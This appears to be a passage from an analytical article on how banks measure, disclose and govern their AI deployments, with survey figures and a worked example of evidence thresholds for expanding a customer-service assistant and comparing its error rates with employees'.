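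Deloitte claims a much larger benefit from oversight. In its statistical model, a bank that scores 10 points higher on Deloitte's governance index has revenue growth 10 percentage points higher, which would double the average growth of the banks surveyed. That is implausibly large for an effect of governance. The growth took place between the 2023–24 and 2024–25 financial years, but the survey measured governance in 2026, so banks that were already growing may have had more money to spend on governance. Deloitte, which sells advice on AI governance, acknowledges that the model leaves out the costs of improving governance.

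### What banks disclose about value and oversight

Banks increasingly publish what they gain from AI. BetaNews' *US companies dominate as banks race to adopt AI* reports that Evident, which tracks AI at 50 large banks, found eight that gave a figure for their whole AI portfolio. Only three of those gave both the value achieved and the value expected. By the second quarter of 2026, 16 banks had given such a portfolio-wide figure, according to Evident's *AI Use Case Trends in Banking* (2026). Minfin, a Ukrainian financial website, reported 12 in October, so the counts may use different definitions.

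Banks have become less likely to disclose the outcomes of individual AI uses. The 50 banks announced 93 new uses in that quarter and disclosed an outcome for only 27% of them (about 25), down from 41% in the previous quarter. They reported more revenue from one in ten of those 25 or so uses.

No large bank appears to publish how much it spends on checking its AI or how many people do the checking. PYMNTS reports that Bank of America plans to double its AI budget next year, but the $400 million that its chief executive gave as the cost of its AI projects is a single total, with no separate figure for oversight.

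Staff numbers have the same gap. DIGIT reports that Evident counts nearly 90,000 AI employees at the 50 banks, but this total combines the people who manage the risks of AI models with the developers and data engineers who build them. newmoney's *JPMorgan* reports that the fastest-growing group is people who help colleagues adopt AI, up 21% in a year. The FR's *5 takeaways from Evident’s Responsible AI Report* reports that the number of banks with a responsible-AI role had more than doubled from 15 in 2023. A bank with such a role might have a team of 50 or one person with other duties.

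Minfin also reports that 80% of leading banks have extended controls, such as checks on models' data and answers, compared with 40% of the other banks in the index. These figures don't show how many errors the checks find. A bank could disclose much more in one sentence. The example bank could state its £300 million target, its £14 million of oversight spending, its 120 million conversations a year and the upper limit on serious errors among them.

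### A rule for expansion

Marilin Pikaro, a director at the European Banking Authority, says in IT-Online's *Banks expect to hand decisions to AI* (2026) that banks should not expand even a compelling use of AI faster than they can manage its risks. Deloitte likewise wants boards to be ready to hold back further growth until oversight catches up, but neither specifies how a board would know when oversight is adequate.

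The example bank allows an AI use to take on more conversations or more authority only when it has met conditions that compliance staff wrote down beforehand. If evidence is missing, the bank refuses the expansion. It never changes volume and authority at the same time, so that it can tell which change caused a problem. If the use later fails to stay within its limit, it automatically returns to the previous level while staff investigate.

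| Proposed change | Evidence needed first |
|---|---|
| Double the card-fee assistant's volume to 2 million conversations a month | About 26,300 clean random reviews; enough trained staff to take over if it fails |
| Let it refund fees of up to £10 | 3,000 proposed refunds in a row that employees judged correct; tests in which the payment system rejected every larger refund |
| Let it answer customers who are in debt | A new claim, new tests and a Tier 2 ranking; its record on card fees does not count |

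If the bank doubled the volume, it would need more than double the 12,000 random reviews because the limit stays at 500 errors. Errors among the flagged conversations would also double, to as many as 195, so only 305 would be allowed among the others.

The refund permission needs fewer reviews because the software caps the harm. After 3,000 correct refunds, the bank can be 95% confident that fewer than 1 in 1,000 are wrong. At that error rate, if the assistant made 10,000 refunds a month, the mistaken ones would cost the bank at most about £100. The cap doesn't protect customers whom the assistant wrongly refuses, so employees have to review refusals too.

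Many banks would struggle to meet even basic conditions. IT-Online reports on a survey of 300 banking leaders in which 42% lacked defined kill switches, only 19% monitored drift in real time and 92% had at least one language model outside formal governance. Yet 76% of the banks expected AI to make risk and credit decisions autonomously at scale by 2031. SAS and Microsoft, which both sell AI products to banks, took part in the research.

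Deloitte's figures are more favorable in one respect, with 54% of banks monitoring at least their key risks continuously or nearly so. But its survey is not entirely reliable. Deloitte reports that 72% of banks have less than half of their AI uses in a central register, but that the average share registered is around 70%. These figures can't both be true of the same banks, because even if the other 28% recorded all their uses, the average would be below 64%.

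### Delay and human error

A slow approval process can cost more than the oversight. If the example bank's rule held back a tenth of the £300 million for six months, the bank would lose £15 million, slightly more than a year of the controls described above. Delay can also make the eventual launch less safe. Deloitte warns that banks that hesitate too long may later rush AI into use because competitors have it. The bank can reduce delays by giving compliance staff a deadline for each decision and asking for less evidence where mistakes do little harm and are easy to reverse.

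A more serious objection is that the rule holds AI to a standard that nobody applied to employees. Suppose employees make a serious error in 1 of 2,000 conversations and the assistant in 1 of 10,000. If the bank delays moving a million conversations a month to the assistant, employees will make 500 serious errors a month in those conversations, while the assistant would have made 100. The delay therefore harms 400 more customers each month.

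It is uncertain whether employees make more errors, because banks do not appear to publish serious-error rates for human customer service. The European bank that uses Gradient Labs' agent requires 95% quality from its staff, but that figure is a target and does not measure serious errors.

A lower average error rate would not be enough either, because a single fault in an AI system can affect so many customers. If the assistant made 100 serious errors in a typical month but also misquoted a fee in 100,000 conversations once every two years, its true average would be nearly 4,300 a month, far more than the employees' 500. The bank should therefore use the human error rate to set the ordinary limit, and separately require proof that it can detect and stop a widespread fault within hours.

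To measure employees' rate of serious errors fairly, the bank could extend its fallback test, which sends a random 2,000 Tier 3 conversations to staff for a day. The conversations employees handle now wouldn't give a fair comparison, because the AI passes them the difficult ones. After 15 test days, the bank would have 30,000 human conversations to compare with 30,000 of the assistant's. If the rates above are right, reviewers who see only the text and don't know who wrote the answers should find about 15 serious errors by employees and three by the assistant. A gap that large would rarely arise by chance. The bank has to do this before it cuts the jobs, while it still has enough experienced employees for a fair comparison.
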